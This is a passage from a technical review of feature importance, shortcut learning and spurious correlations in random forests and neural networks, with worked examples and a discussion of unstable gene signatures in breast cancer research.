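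Forests have some protection, because a tree can only predict values seen in training. On a dataset of Boston house prices, shuffling one zoning variable gave it an importance of about 220 in a linear regression with interaction terms. When Borgonovo and colleagues restricted the shuffling, that score fell to 0.72, while the forest's scores changed much less.

One remedy is *conditional permutation*, which shuffles a feature only among cases that are similar in the features correlated with it. Strobl and colleagues give the example of hospitals, where more surgical complications are associated with higher mortality, but the correlation disappears when researchers compare patients whose illnesses are equally severe. Shuffling complication rates across all hospitals would make them look important, but shuffling them only among hospitals with similarly ill patients would not. The method forms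 groups of similar cases from the splits the forest has already made.

Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, note that this calculation works well for up to about 500 cases but becomes computationally intractable as the sample grows. They propose first checking whether the faster-to-compute score is trustworthy. Their test measures how far each shuffled case lies from the training cases in the same final group of a tree, and compares this with the distance that results from shuffling an added random feature. A larger distance indicates extrapolation. The test worked on small simulated datasets but began to fail well before the number of features reached the thousands, because all distances become similar in high dimensions. Foote and Krizanc suggest combining the features into a few sparse components before testing, but an analyst then learns the importance of components rather than of single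 genes.

A second drawback of conditional scores is that a core feature with a near-duplicate scores close to zero, since the duplicate can replace it. In one of Foote and Krizanc's simulations, eight features had equal weights in the response. Six of them formed two correlated groups of three, and the other two were independent. Ordinary permutation ranked the two independent features last, and conditional permutation ranked them first, so neither ranking reflected the equal weights.

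Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, consider this underestimation as serious a problem as extrapolation. Their method moves a feature by a small step from its actual value, records the change in the prediction, and adds up these changes along paths that stay close to real cases. For a linear model, the importance it assigns to a feature depends on the feature's weight and spread, not on its correlations with other features. The method also needs much less computation.

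Borgonovo and colleagues instead measure what each feature adds beyond all the others. Their method predicts each feature from the others and shuffles only the unpredicted remainder, after a transformation that keeps the new values within the observed range. On their ten-feature test, the scores came close to the correct values for the linear model and the network, though the forest's scores varied more. They also tried two scores of their own based on accumulated local effects. One was far from the correct values. The other treated the two correlated features as though they were independent, which is wrong for measuring unique information but right for recovering the weights.

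The choice of score depends on the purpose. A geneticist looking for the region around a disease variant may want high scores for all the markers in it, while someone deciding which single gene to target needs to know what that gene contributes by itself. Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, built this choice into conditional permutation, with a threshold that moves the score towards a feature's overall association or its unique contribution.

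An importance score computed after training cannot correct what the forest learned. If a forest split on X₃ because it was a proxy for X₁ and X₂, then its predictions depend on X₃, and an accurate score for X₃ should be high.

### When adding noise improves accuracy

Another way to avoid impossible cases is to remove a feature, train a new forest and compare its accuracy with the original's. Mentch and Zhou (2020), in *Getting Better from Worse*, found that accuracy can fall even when the removed feature is pure noise, so a drop doesn't prove that the feature was informative.

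One simulation study tested *bagging*, a random forest in which every feature is a candidate at every node. The data had 100 cases and five relevant features, plus up to 250 added columns of random numbers. When the signal had only 1% of the variance of the noise in the response, accuracy kept improving as the number of added columns grew. With about 25 or more added columns, bagging outperformed the best random forest trained on the original five features. When the signal had 14% of the noise variance, the first 50 or so columns improved accuracy and further ones reduced it. Noise columns that were correlated with the relevant features, but added no information of their own, sometimes improved accuracy even when the signal was stronger.

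Mentch and Zhou also tested bagging with extra columns on 14 real datasets, adding noise to the responses to weaken the signal. With enough added noise, it did better than ordinary bagging on 12 of them. The two exceptions had the most original features, 468 and 1,142. Many of those features were probably noise already, which would leave little for the new columns to contribute.

The explanation is *regularization*, which means deliberately holding a model back from fitting its training data too closely. In a simplified linear version of a forest with uncorrelated features, each model in the ensemble includes only some features. A feature's weight in the averaged model is then

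final weight = γ × estimated weight,

where γ is the share of the models that include the feature. Noise columns sometimes win a place by chance, which lowers γ for the others and shrinks their weights towards zero. Restricting the candidates at each node, as a random forest does, has the same effect.

Shrinking helps when the estimates are poor. If the true weight is b and the estimate has a variance of v, the expected squared error after shrinking is

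(1 − γ)²b² + γ²v,

which is smallest at γ = b²/(b² + v). When the estimate is as uncertain as the weight is large (v = b²), halving the weight halves the error. With a strong signal, v is small and shrinking mostly adds error, which explains why the noise columns eventually did harm. For linear regression, Mentch and Zhou cite a theorem by Kobak and colleagues. It proves that adding more and more noise columns of suitably small variance gives the same result as ridge regression, a standard method that penalizes large weights.

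As a result, tests of importance can pass irrelevant features too often. Mentch and Zhou trained one bagged ensemble with a set of noise features and another without them, then tested whether the first was significantly more accurate. At a 5% significance level, noise features should pass 5% of the time, but they passed nearly 30% of the time when the signal was weak and there were many of them. Mentch and Zhou warn against reading much into the exact rate, since a more powerful test would have passed them even more often.

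They then replaced the noise features with fresh random ones instead of dropping them. Both ensembles now had the same number of columns and amount of regularization, and the rate stayed near 5%. But this worked only because the replacements came from the same distribution as the originals. When the originals had a correlation of 0.7 with a relevant feature and the replacements were independent, the test passed the useless features very often at all but the weakest signals. Simple shuffling also produces independent replacements, because it destroys a feature's correlations with the others.

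Mentch and Zhou consider the tests sound. The noise features did improve the predictions, but it is a mistake to conclude from this that they carry information about the response. The two suggest testing whether a feature helps more than a random substitute with the same distribution would, which is the idea behind knockoffs.

### Hidden causes behind many features

In the five-feature example, the relevant features were at least among the measurements. Sometimes the real cause is missing. If one laboratory processed most of the tumour samples and its equipment shifted the readings of many genes, all those genes would be correlated with the diagnosis. Statisticians call such an unmeasured common cause a *hidden confounder*. Ulmer, Scheidegger and Bühlmann (2025), in *Spectrally Deconfounded Random Forests*, describe the situation with two equations:

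features = effects of hidden factors + independent variation

response = f(features) + effects of hidden factors + noise

An ordinary forest learns the best prediction of the response from the features, which includes both f and any information the features carry about the hidden factors. That information improves accuracy on data from the same source, but predictions that rely on it can fail wherever the hidden factors behave differently.

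In one simulated dataset with 1,000 cases, 500 features and 20 hidden factors, only four features affected the response directly. The ordinary forest ranked the highest of these 134th and the lowest near the bottom of the list. The deconfounded forest ranked all four at the top, although the fourth barely stood out from the other features.

The method assumes that the hidden factors affect many features. These features then vary together, so the factors show up in the directions along which the data vary most. The algorithm finds these directions and their strengths with a singular value decomposition, then caps the strengths at their median. It rescales the prediction errors in the same way and grows the trees to minimize the result. This gives less weight to errors along the dominant directions, so fitting the hidden factors does little to reduce the rescaled errors.

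Ulmer and colleagues found that the method performed almost as well as an ordinary forest when there was no confounding. When the hidden factors affected only some features, it did better than an ordinary forest, and with about 40% of the features affected it performed almost as if there were no confounding. The theory assumes that the hidden factors are few and have linear effects, and that the features aren't correlated for other reasons. If a real biological process affected hundreds of genes and caused the disease through them, the algorithm couldn't distinguish it from a laboratory artefact.

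Nava, Bühlmann and Sigrist (2026), in *Spectrally Deconfounded Gradient Boosting*, extended the idea to boosting, which adds trees one at a time, each fitted to the errors that remain. Their method ran several orders of magnitude faster than the deconfounded forest and also handles yes-or-no labels, though the improvement was smaller there. They also found that ordinary boosting added too many trees when cross-validation was used to decide when to stop, because the held-out folds contained the same confounding as the training folds, so learning it improved the validation score.

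### Forests compared with neural networks

A tree can ignore a feature by never splitting on it. A standard neural network starts with a random weight on every input, so it has to learn from the data that thousands of those weights should be close to zero. This is a reason to expect uninformative features to harm networks more than trees. The argument is weaker for a forest that considers 100 of 10,000 features at each node, because most of its nodes have only noise to split on.

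Other differences between networks and forests can matter more. On Borgonovo and colleagues' ten-feature test, which included one irrelevant feature, the network explained 99% of the variance and the forest 85%. The response was a weighted sum of the features, which a network can represent easily but a forest has to approximate with a step function.

Broader comparisons also have no overall winner. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) reviews tests of tabular foundation models, networks that train on many artificial tables and can then predict outcomes in a new table without further training. One of them, TabPFN, outperformed boosted trees on small datasets. Across 142 datasets, such models did best on small and medium-sized tables when the test data came from the same source as the training data. Elsewhere, including on data that shifted over time or between groups, tree-based methods and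 other deep networks were competitive or better.

These rankings combine the effects of sample size, the shape of the relationships and the number of useless columns. A direct comparison would add random columns to the same tables and track each model's accuracy. Even then, a forest that stayed accurate might still be splitting on the random columns and benefiting from the regularization they provide, as in Mentch and Zhou's experiments.

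## How neural networks come to rely on correlated features

A neural network learns by reducing its average error on the training cases, and the average error doesn't depend on what the labels mean. Suppose a core feature and a spurious feature have the same value in every training case, and a linear model predicts

w_c × core + w_s × spurious.

If the core feature alone gives the right answer, and the spurious feature always equals it in the training data, then any two weights that add up to 1 also give the right answer, from (1, 0) to (0, 1). These weights all have the same training error, so something else about the training must determine which ones the network learns.

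A feature's scale also affects how much a network relies on it. Networks learn by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly changes the weights a little in the direction that lowers the error fastest. If the weights start at zero, two identical features each get a weight of 0.5. If the spurious feature's values are three times as large, its weight moves three times as far, and each unit of weight has three times the effect. The weights end up at 0.1 and 0.3, and the spurious feature contributes 90% of the prediction. Decision trees don't have this bias, because their splits depend only on the order of a feature's values. Developers can rescale the inputs to a common spread, but this doesn't remove the difference in size between a small bird and the large background behind it.

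Networks can rely on a spurious feature even though the core feature usually predicts somewhat better and so gives a lower average error.

### How a penalty shifts weight to a spurious feature

Ridge regression shows this with only two features. Suppose the response is the core feature plus noise, both features have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Ridge regression minimizes

average squared error + λ(w_c² + w_s²),

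where λ is the size of the penalty. With unlimited data, the solution is

w_c = (λ + 0.36) / ((1 + λ)² − 0.64)

w_s = 0.8λ / ((1 + λ)² − 0.64).

The table shows the weights for three penalties and the squared error each adds on data from the same source and on data where the two features are independent.

| Penalty λ | Core weight | Spurious weight | Added error, same source | Added error, independent features |
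|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.28 |

The penalty is smaller when the weight is split between the two features, because it squares the weights. Changing them from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) halves the sum of their squares, which lowers the penalty by 0.25 when its coefficient is 0.5. Because the features are so similar, the error rises by only 0.1, and the total loss falls.

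A feature's scale also affects how much the model relies on it. If the spurious feature is three times larger, a third of the weight has the same effect, so using it incurs less of the penalty. At a penalty of 0.5, a one-standard-deviation change in the core feature then moves the prediction by 0.44, down from 0.53, and one in the spurious feature moves it by 0.42, up from 0.25.

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analyse the same problem with many core and spurious features. To measure reliance, they replace a case's core features with those of an unrelated case and keep its spurious features, as if pasting a truck in front of a boat's background. Their measure is

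C = covariance(model's output for the mixed case, original label).

If the model doesn't use the background, C is zero. In the two-feature example, C is 0.8 × w_s, or about 0.11 at a penalty of 0.1 and 0.20 at a penalty of 0.5.

Bombari and Mondelli derive upper limits on C that depend on the covariance of the data. One limit is higher when the core features predict the spurious ones more accurately. In the example, the core feature leaves 0.36 of the spurious feature's variance unexplained, and the limit would be higher if this fraction were smaller. The limit also rises with the largest variance of the spurious features in any one direction, which they interpret as simplicity. For example, a background has large variance in a few directions if its pixels vary together in a few consistent patterns. When they evened out the variance across directions in photographs of boats and trucks, C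 fell.

C also depends on the penalty. As the penalty increases, C rises from zero and eventually falls, peaking at a penalty of 0.6 in the example. The fall happens because all the model's outputs are shrinking, not because the model relies more on the core feature. The ratio of the spurious weight to the core weight keeps rising towards 0.8.

Shrinking the weights can reduce error in finite samples, as adding noise columns did for bagging, though a penalty would be unnecessary with unlimited data. With 20 cases and noise of variance 1, an unpenalized fit gives the spurious feature a weight that averages zero but has a standard deviation of about 0.4. By a rough calculation, a penalty of about 0.1 gives the lowest error on data from the same source, and C is still rising at that value.

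Bombari and Mondelli prove more generally that the penalty that minimizes same-source error is always in the range where reliance on the spurious features is positive and rising. The proof assumes that there are enough samples per feature and that the core features are uncorrelated with one another and have equal variance. Under these conditions, a developer who tunes the penalty on a same-source test set will get a model that relies somewhat on the spurious features, because they help predict the label in that set.

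Greater average reliance on a correlated feature doesn't always increase error on data where the features are independent. In the 20-case example, a penalty of 0.1 lowers this error from about 0.28 to 0.19, because the weights vary less between training sets, which more than offsets the extra reliance. With unlimited data, the same penalty would only raise the error.

A neural network can show the effects of a penalty even when it is trained without one. Bombari and Mondelli trained a two-layer network on coloured digits and on the boats and trucks, and it relied on the spurious features even with the penalty close to zero. To explain this, they studied a simpler network whose first layer is random and fixed, so training changes only the second. When this network has far more units than training examples, its predictions approach those of ridge regression with a positive penalty. The size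 of this implicit penalty depends on how nonlinear the units' activation function is. In one test, tanh gave an implicit penalty of about 0.05 and clear reliance on the spurious features, while a nearly linear function gave about 0.005 and almost no reliance.

### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's *predictivity*, which is how often it indicates the right label, from its *availability*, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input and use it. A larger scale makes a feature more available without making it more predictive.

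They generated data from one core and one shortcut feature, spread over 100 input numbers. The core feature alone was right 90% of the time and the shortcut at most as often. They made the shortcut more available by multiplying its scale. Because the features were correlated, even an ideal classifier might use the shortcut to some extent, so they measured

shortcut bias = model's reliance on the shortcut − ideal classifier's reliance.

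When both features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. With a large enough difference in scale, they relied more on the larger-scale feature, the shortcut, even when it was less predictive than the core feature. For example, networks were biased towards a shortcut that was right 85% of the time and had 64 times the scale of the core feature. Deeper networks were more biased towards the shortcut.

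Linear models had little bias, but adding one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. This fits the ridge example, where scale has no effect at a penalty of zero, and Bombari and Mondelli's finding that nonlinear units act like a penalty. Hermann and colleagues also give a theoretical account for very wide two-layer networks. A linear network is equally sensitive to both features whatever their scale. A network with *ReLU* units, which turn negative values into zero, is more sensitive to the feature for which

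scale × distance between the class averages

is larger. By this rule, a shortcut that is right 85% of the time would outweigh a core feature that is right 90% of the time once its scale was about 1.24 times as large. The theory relies on several approximations, however, and gives the direction of the bias but not a practical estimate of its size.

In images, a feature can be more available because it covers more pixels. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on images of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label. The network was biased towards the larger shape even when that shape was less predictive. They then used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. As the background became more predictive in training, accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell much more than it would have for an ideal classifier. Enlarging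 the birds, removing patches of the background or removing its colour raised this accuracy.

### Simplicity bias and the amount of data

Many researchers describe the same preference as a *simplicity bias*, a tendency of networks to learn simple functions before complex ones or instead of them. They don't agree on what "simple" means. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) reviews several definitions, including the number of straight pieces in the boundary between classes, the number of parameters a model needs to learn the feature, and how well a linear probe can read the feature from an untrained network. These measures probably agree in many practical cases, but the claim that networks prefer "simple" features is hard to test without choosing a measure in advance.

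Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, measure simplicity in bits. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels, whose expected length is, apart from a part that is the same for every rule,

bits to describe the rule + N × extra bits per case,

where N is the number of cases. The extra bits are the cost of correcting the rule's predictions. A simple shortcut has a short description but needs more corrections.

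Suppose the core feature predicts perfectly, but its rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut's. A shortcut that is right 80% of the time needs about 0.72 extra bits per case to correct its errors, so the core rule becomes the shorter description after about 1,400 cases. If the shortcut is right 99% of the time, this takes about 12,400 cases. More data from the same source can therefore change which feature a network uses.

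More data can also have the opposite effect. If each hospital prints its own complicated watermarks on its scans, a model could memorize them to identify the hospital and then use the correlations specific to it. Memorizing the watermarks makes the model's description longer, which is worthwhile only when there are many cases. Marty and colleagues tested both predictions on images of handwritten digits with spurious colours and watermarks, and the networks switched features in the order the theory predicts.

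The type of network also matters. Paren used labels that depend on whether the number of ones in a hidden subset of bits is odd or even. Adding bits makes this feature harder to learn but no less predictive. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, performed better with noisy labels but poorly on complex features. Plain fully connected networks overfitted more but improved steadily with more data, even on complex features. The Transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings, so the architecture may not explain the whole difference.

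A network that does not use a complex feature may still be able to learn it. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method that trains a network, finds the strongest directions in its weights, and trains again while blocking those directions. The method forced the network to extract more information from the data, without anyone specifying which features were spurious.

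### A proof that a shortcut can suppress the core feature

Description length predicts which feature an ideal learner would choose, but not what happens during training. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) follow the training of a two-layer network step by step. Each case has d inputs, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two inputs differ and −1 if they match, a rule known as exclusive-or (XOR). Neither of these inputs predicts the label by itself. The third input is the shortcut, which equals the label in most cases. The remaining inputs are random.

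Each hidden unit has a weight on every input and an output weight that determines which label it supports. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) adjusts all these weights, using a fresh batch of cases at every step. Training goes through three phases:

1. **Alignment (phase Ia).** The weights start small and random. Within a very short time, each unit's weight on the third input has the same sign as its output weight, so the unit supports the label that the shortcut indicates.
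2. **Rapid growth (phase Ib).** The shortcut weights grow exponentially. The XOR weights also grow in proportion to their size, but they get a smaller initial push, by a factor of about √d. With 10,000 inputs, that is a factor of 100. By the end of this phase, the predictions almost always follow the third input.
3. **Suppression (phase II).** This phase takes up most of the training. The network is now right about the majority cases, and the more confident it becomes, the less they change the weights. The shortcut weights grow more slowly, and the XOR weights hardly grow at all.

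The main theorem describes the network's accuracy at the point in training when a comparable network would have learned XOR if the third input had been random. As d increases, accuracy at that point approaches 1 on the majority and 0 on the minority, although guessing would get half of the minority cases right. A test set from the same source would contain very few minority cases, so the network's accuracy on it would be almost perfect.

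The theorem requires a correlation so strong that the minority's share of the cases approaches zero faster than 1/log d as the number of inputs, d, grows. It also covers only a limited training time and doesn't rule out that the network learns XOR later.

LaBonte and Muthukumar give evidence that it can do so when the correlation is weaker. The growth of the shortcut weights in phase II is roughly proportional to

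1 − minority share − confidence in the shortcut,

where confidence is the probability that the network gives to the label the shortcut indicates. With a minority share of 10%, growth reverses once this confidence exceeds 90%. The shortcut weights then shrink, which gives the XOR weights a chance to grow.

In simulations with 100 inputs and a large enough minority, several units picked up XOR after about 500 steps, and the networks eventually classified both groups perfectly. The units split into two sets, one for XOR and one for the shortcut, and the network did not forget the shortcut. (Last-layer retraining, a repair method, depends on the core feature being present in the network in this way.)

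An idealized calculation for a single unit suggests how much the minority matters. If m is the minority share, the XOR weight grows at a rate of

2m(1 − m) × ln((1 − m)/m).

This is about 0.40 for a 10% minority and 0.09 for a 1% minority, so a minority one-tenth the size makes learning XOR about four times slower. There is still no full proof for constant minority shares.

The same order of learning appears in image data. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained networks on coloured digits and found that they learned the colour quickly and the digit only later. Adding random noise to the images increased the shortcut bias, while training on smaller batches reduced it. Their theory assumes that separate parts of the network handle the core feature and the shortcut. The XOR simulations support this assumption but do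 not prove that it holds for image networks.

### Do larger networks rely more on shortcuts?

In 2020, larger models seemed to be more vulnerable to spurious correlations. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, trained models of different sizes, including *overparameterized* ones, which are larger than they need to be to fit every training case. They gave rare groups extra weight during training, so that every group counted equally, and recorded the error in the worst group, such as blond men in CelebA. On CelebA, worst-group error was 25.6% for the smallest network and more than 60% for the largest networks. On Waterbirds, it was 26.6% for the best small model and at least 42.4% for the models large enough to fit every training case. Average error, however, fell as models grew.

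They explained this by the number of cases a model has to memorize. In one of their simulations, 90% of the 3,000 cases followed the spurious correlation. A model that uses the nearly noiseless spurious features has to memorize the other 300. The core features were much noisier, and a rule based on them alone would misclassify about 16% of all cases, so a model that uses them has to memorize about 480. If training favours the solution that memorizes less, the model will use the spurious features. A small model can't memorize the exceptions, and errors on them add more to the training loss because they are given extra weight, so it has to use the core features.

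Sagawa and colleagues proved a version of this for a linear model with many added noise features. When at least 2,000 of every 2,001 cases follow a nearly noiseless spurious feature, the worst-group error of a large enough model is at least two-thirds. Without the noise features, it can be below a quarter. Giving rare groups extra weight doesn't change the large model's final solution. Discarding majority cases until all groups are the same size helps, because a model that used the spurious feature would then have to memorize half of the remaining cases. On CelebA, this left 3.4% of the data for training but reduced a large network's worst-group error to 15.1%.

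Later work showed that the harm from size depends on how developers train the model. Sagawa and colleagues had already found that without extra weight for rare groups, worst-group error was poor at every size. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, tested ordinary training more widely, using several architectures on image and text data. Larger models never did clearly worse on the worst group, and on Waterbirds and a language dataset, larger pretrained models did better than smaller ones. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) also reports that size can hurt but generally helps with suitable pretraining and balanced classes.

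Memorization is also no longer the main explanation in theoretical work. LaBonte and Muthukumar's network is trained on new examples at every step, so it has no fixed training set to memorize, yet it still learns the shortcut first. In Bombari and Mondelli's random-feature model, the implicit penalty doesn't depend on the number of units once there are enough of them, so adding more would not make the model rely more on spurious features. Networks can learn shortcuts without memorization, but it may still explain what Sagawa and colleagues observed when they gave rare groups extra weight.

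### Generative classifiers

The networks described so far are *discriminative* classifiers, which learn the probability of the label given the input. A *generative* classifier learns the probability of the input given each label, and then chooses the label with the highest

P(input | label) × P(label).

A discriminative classifier can label most waterbirds correctly by detecting the watery background, without learning anything about birds. To perform well, a generative classifier has to model the whole input, including the bird.

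Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, compared generative and discriminative classifiers on five datasets. For images, they used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. Their classifier adds noise to an image, tries to remove it once for each possible label, and picks the label with the smallest error. For text, they trained a language model to predict each comment from its label, word by word. They also tested three methods meant to make discriminative classifiers rely less on spurious features. None of the classifiers used information about which cases had the spurious feature.

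The table gives accuracy in percent. "Shifted" accuracy is measured on the worst group for Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments (online comments labelled as toxic or not), on tissue slides from a new hospital for Camelyon17, and on satellite images from the worst region at a later time for FMoW.

| Dataset | Same source: ordinary | Same source: generative | Shifted: ordinary | Shifted: best of the three methods | Shifted: generative |
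|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 96.8 | 32.2 | 32.9 | 79.4 |
| CelebA | 92.4 | 91.2 | 50.5 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW | 51.1 | 62.8 | 27.5 | 31.8 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments | 90.6 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 58.1 | 61.4 |

The generative classifiers had the highest shifted accuracy on all five datasets, but their advantage varied widely. On Waterbirds, they beat ordinary training by 47 percentage points. On CelebA, they beat the best discriminative method by only half a point, and on CivilComments they lost almost 11 points of same-source accuracy. Methods that do use group information can achieve more. Training on Sagawa and colleagues' balanced subset of CelebA gave a worst-group accuracy of about 85%, though they needed each person's recorded gender to construct it.

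Li and colleagues tested several explanations for the generative models' advantage. During training on CivilComments, the discriminative model soon stopped learning from the majority cases, much as in phase II of the XOR analysis, while the generative model kept learning from both majority and minority cases. Training a discriminative model to predict the text as well as the label did not help. Its worst-group accuracy was 35.4%, compared with 35.7% without the extra task and 61.4% for a generative model of the same size. Larger discriminative networks did no better on Waterbirds, which suggests that size does not explain the advantage there. The diffusion model used on the image datasets had 395 million parameters, and the smallest discriminative network had 26 million.

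Li and colleagues compared only models trained from scratch, but developers often start from pretrained networks, which Pham and colleagues found can do better on the worst-performing group. Generative classifiers must also evaluate the input separately for every label, and diffusion models do so many times per label. Li and colleagues say this currently takes an impractical amount of computation.

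Generative classifiers do not always do better under shift. Li and colleagues simulated data with a core feature, a shortcut that was right 90% of the time, and 1,024 noise features. When the core feature had a low standard deviation within each class (0.15), a simple generative classifier put almost no weight on the shortcut after as few as 16 training cases. Logistic regression, a standard discriminative method, needed thousands of cases to do the same. When the standard deviation was raised to 0.6, the generative classifier did worse than logistic regression on both same-source and shifted data. Li and colleagues suspect that generative classifiers rely most on whichever features predict the label most consistently. This helps when those are the core features, but not when a shortcut is more consistent, as a hospital's metal marker can be compared with the signs of pneumonia.

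## Different feature sets that predict equally well

In the bird photographs, a network could rely on the bird or on the background. In gene data, hundreds of features may carry the same signal, so a model can predict about as well with many different subsets of them. The subset it uses depends partly on which patients were in the sample and on random choices in the training algorithm.

### One hidden factor behind a thousand genes

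Suppose a study measures the activity of 10,000 genes in tumours, and 1,000 of them are more active when the tumour's cells divide faster. The activity of each of these 1,000 genes has a correlation of 0.5 with the division rate, and the rest of its variation is random. Disease severity has a correlation of 0.6 with the division rate and doesn't depend directly on any of the genes.

If an analyst averages k of these 1,000 genes, the correlation between the average and the rate of division is

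r / √(r² + (1 − r²)/k), with r = 0.5.

Suppose 1,000 genes each have a correlation of 0.5 with a shared factor and otherwise vary independently, and the factor has a correlation of 0.6 with disease severity. Averaging genes cancels out much of their independent variation, so the average of ten genes has a correlation of 0.88 with the factor, and the average of fifty has a correlation of 0.97. Any fifty genes predict severity equally well, because the average of each set has a correlation of 0.58 with it. The averages of two sets with no genes in common have a correlation of 0.94 with each other. There are about 10⁸⁵ ways to choose the fifty genes.

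Suppose the analyst has 100 patients and keeps the 50 genes most correlated with severity. The true correlation is 0.3 for each of the 1,000 genes, but the measured values typically differ from it by about 0.09. Nearly all of the top 50 will come from the 1,000, so their association with severity is real. But chance determines which of the 1,000 make the list, and a second study of 100 other patients would on average select only two or three of the same genes.

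Changing the random seed, a number that sets a program's random choices, has a similar effect. With a new seed, a random forest considers different candidate genes at each node, so different genes from the thousand end up in the top splits. Growing more trees reduces this effect.

Even random sets drawn from all 10,000 genes carry some of the signal. A random set of 50 contains about five of the 1,000, and its plain average correlates at 0.34 with the rate of division. For a random set of 500, the correlation is about 0.75.

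### Unstable lists, similar predictions

Real gene lists behave much like this. Three early breast-cancer studies produced lists with only a few genes in common, which could have been due to differences in patients, equipment or methods. To rule out these explanations, *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer* (Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues, 2005) applied one method to one dataset of 96 patients and 5,852 genes. The task was to predict whether a patient would stay free of metastases for five years.

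Ein-Dor and colleagues ranked the genes on 77 patients and built one classifier from the top 70 genes, another from the next 70, and so on. Seven of the later groups predicted as well as the top 70, including the genes ranked 701 to 770. Only 19 patients were left for testing, too few to reveal small differences. But when they repeated the analysis with 1,000 different splits of the patients, at least one later group did as well as the top 70 in more than 70% of the splits.

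The top 70 genes also depended on which patients were sampled. When the researchers resampled the patients to imitate separate studies, two lists shared about 12 of their 70 genes on average. The strongest correlations between a gene and the outcome were 0.3 to 0.5, and the sampling error was about 0.1, enough to reorder many of the genes.

Kim (2009), in *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, pooled eight breast-cancer datasets and compared lists of the top 100 genes from different samples of patients. Two lists shared an average of 1.3% of their genes when each came from 100 patients, and 16.6% when each came from 600. Lists from separate studies might overlap less, because two samples of 600 drawn from Kim's 1,372 patients have about 260 patients in common. Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany (2006), in *Thousands of samples are needed to generate a robust gene list*, used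 a model to estimate that a 50% overlap would require 2,000 to 3,000 patients.

Predictions stabilized much sooner. Kim trained classifiers on different samples of 100 patients, and they gave the same prediction for 83% of test patients. With samples of 300, they agreed on 95%. Yet the best average error was about 35%, compared with 50% for guessing. Classifiers that agree this often must make mostly the same mistakes, which is what we would expect if their different genes carried the same signal.

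*Genes and functions from breast cancer signatures* (2018), a review of 33 published gene lists, found that the lists often contained different genes with similar functions. The functions may therefore be a more stable finding than the genes, but a function such as cell division involves so many genes that a list could include some by chance.

### Random gene sets and breast-cancer survival

Cancer researchers often study a mechanism in mice or cultured cells and find a set of genes, called a *signature*, whose activity changes with it. If the signature is associated with survival in patients, they take this as evidence that the mechanism matters in human cancer. *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome* (Venet, Dumont and Detours, 2011) tested this reasoning on 295 Dutch patients.

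Three signatures that had nothing to do with cancer were all significantly associated with survival. One came from the blood cells of people who had laughed after a meal, another reflected where on the body skin cells came from, and the third came from the brains of mice that had been bullied by other mice.

They then collected 47 published breast-cancer signatures and compared each with 1,000 random gene sets of the same size. For each set, they scored patients by a weighted sum of its genes' expression levels, with the weights chosen to make the scores vary as much as possible between patients. They split the patients at the median score and measured how much survival differed between the two groups. They confirmed that 42 of the 47 signatures were associated with survival. But 11 of the 47 had a weaker association than the median random set, and only 18 had a stronger one than 95% of the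 random sets.

Larger random sets were more often significantly associated with survival, as in the example of the thousand genes. More than 90% of sets with over 100 genes were significant at the 5% level, as were all 1,000 sets at each of the two largest sizes, 714 and 1,345 genes. Even single genes were significant 26% of the time. An ordinary significance test checks whether a signature is associated with survival at all, and most sets of genes here were.

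Venet and colleagues traced most of this to cell proliferation, the rate at which cells divide. They took PCNA, a standard marker of proliferation, and found the 131 genes whose activity followed it most closely in normal tissues. The median activity of these genes served as a proliferation index. In the tumours, 58% of all measured genes were correlated with the index. A signature's correlation with the index also accounted for about 90% of the variation in hazard ratios among the 47 signatures. (A *hazard ratio* compares the death rates of two groups.)

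Removing the part of each gene's activity that the proliferation index could predict eliminated most of the association with survival for most signatures. Shuffling the index among patients before adjusting had no such effect, so the adjustment hadn't simply damaged the data. Earlier researchers had tried to rule out proliferation by deleting known cell-division genes from their signatures, but this doesn't work when more than half of all genes carry the proliferation signal.

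A signature can therefore outperform random sets just by measuring proliferation better than they do. Venet and colleagues compare the problem to finding that people live longer in countries with more television sets per household, when both result from national wealth. Their results don't count against using the signatures in the clinic, where a prediction can be useful without explaining the disease. They also stress that they haven't shown that proliferation itself drives breast cancer.

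### Testing random sets on other patients

Liu, Egan and Zacksenhaus (2013), in *A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer*, objected that Venet and colleagues counted associations in either direction, whereas researchers predict the direction of a biological signature in advance, for example that high activity means a worse outcome. Requiring a direction would roughly halve the number of random sets that pass, but it would also halve the 5% that should pass by chance, so random sets would still pass far too often.

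Liu and colleagues also argued that a signature should hold in several independent cohorts (groups of patients), where a random one would fail. The mouse signature had a hazard ratio (1 means no difference) of 2.4 in the Dutch patients but about 0.8 to 1.2 in Liu and colleagues' three tests. Their own 17-gene signature ranked 2nd, 12th and 2nd against 1,000 random signatures in the same tests.

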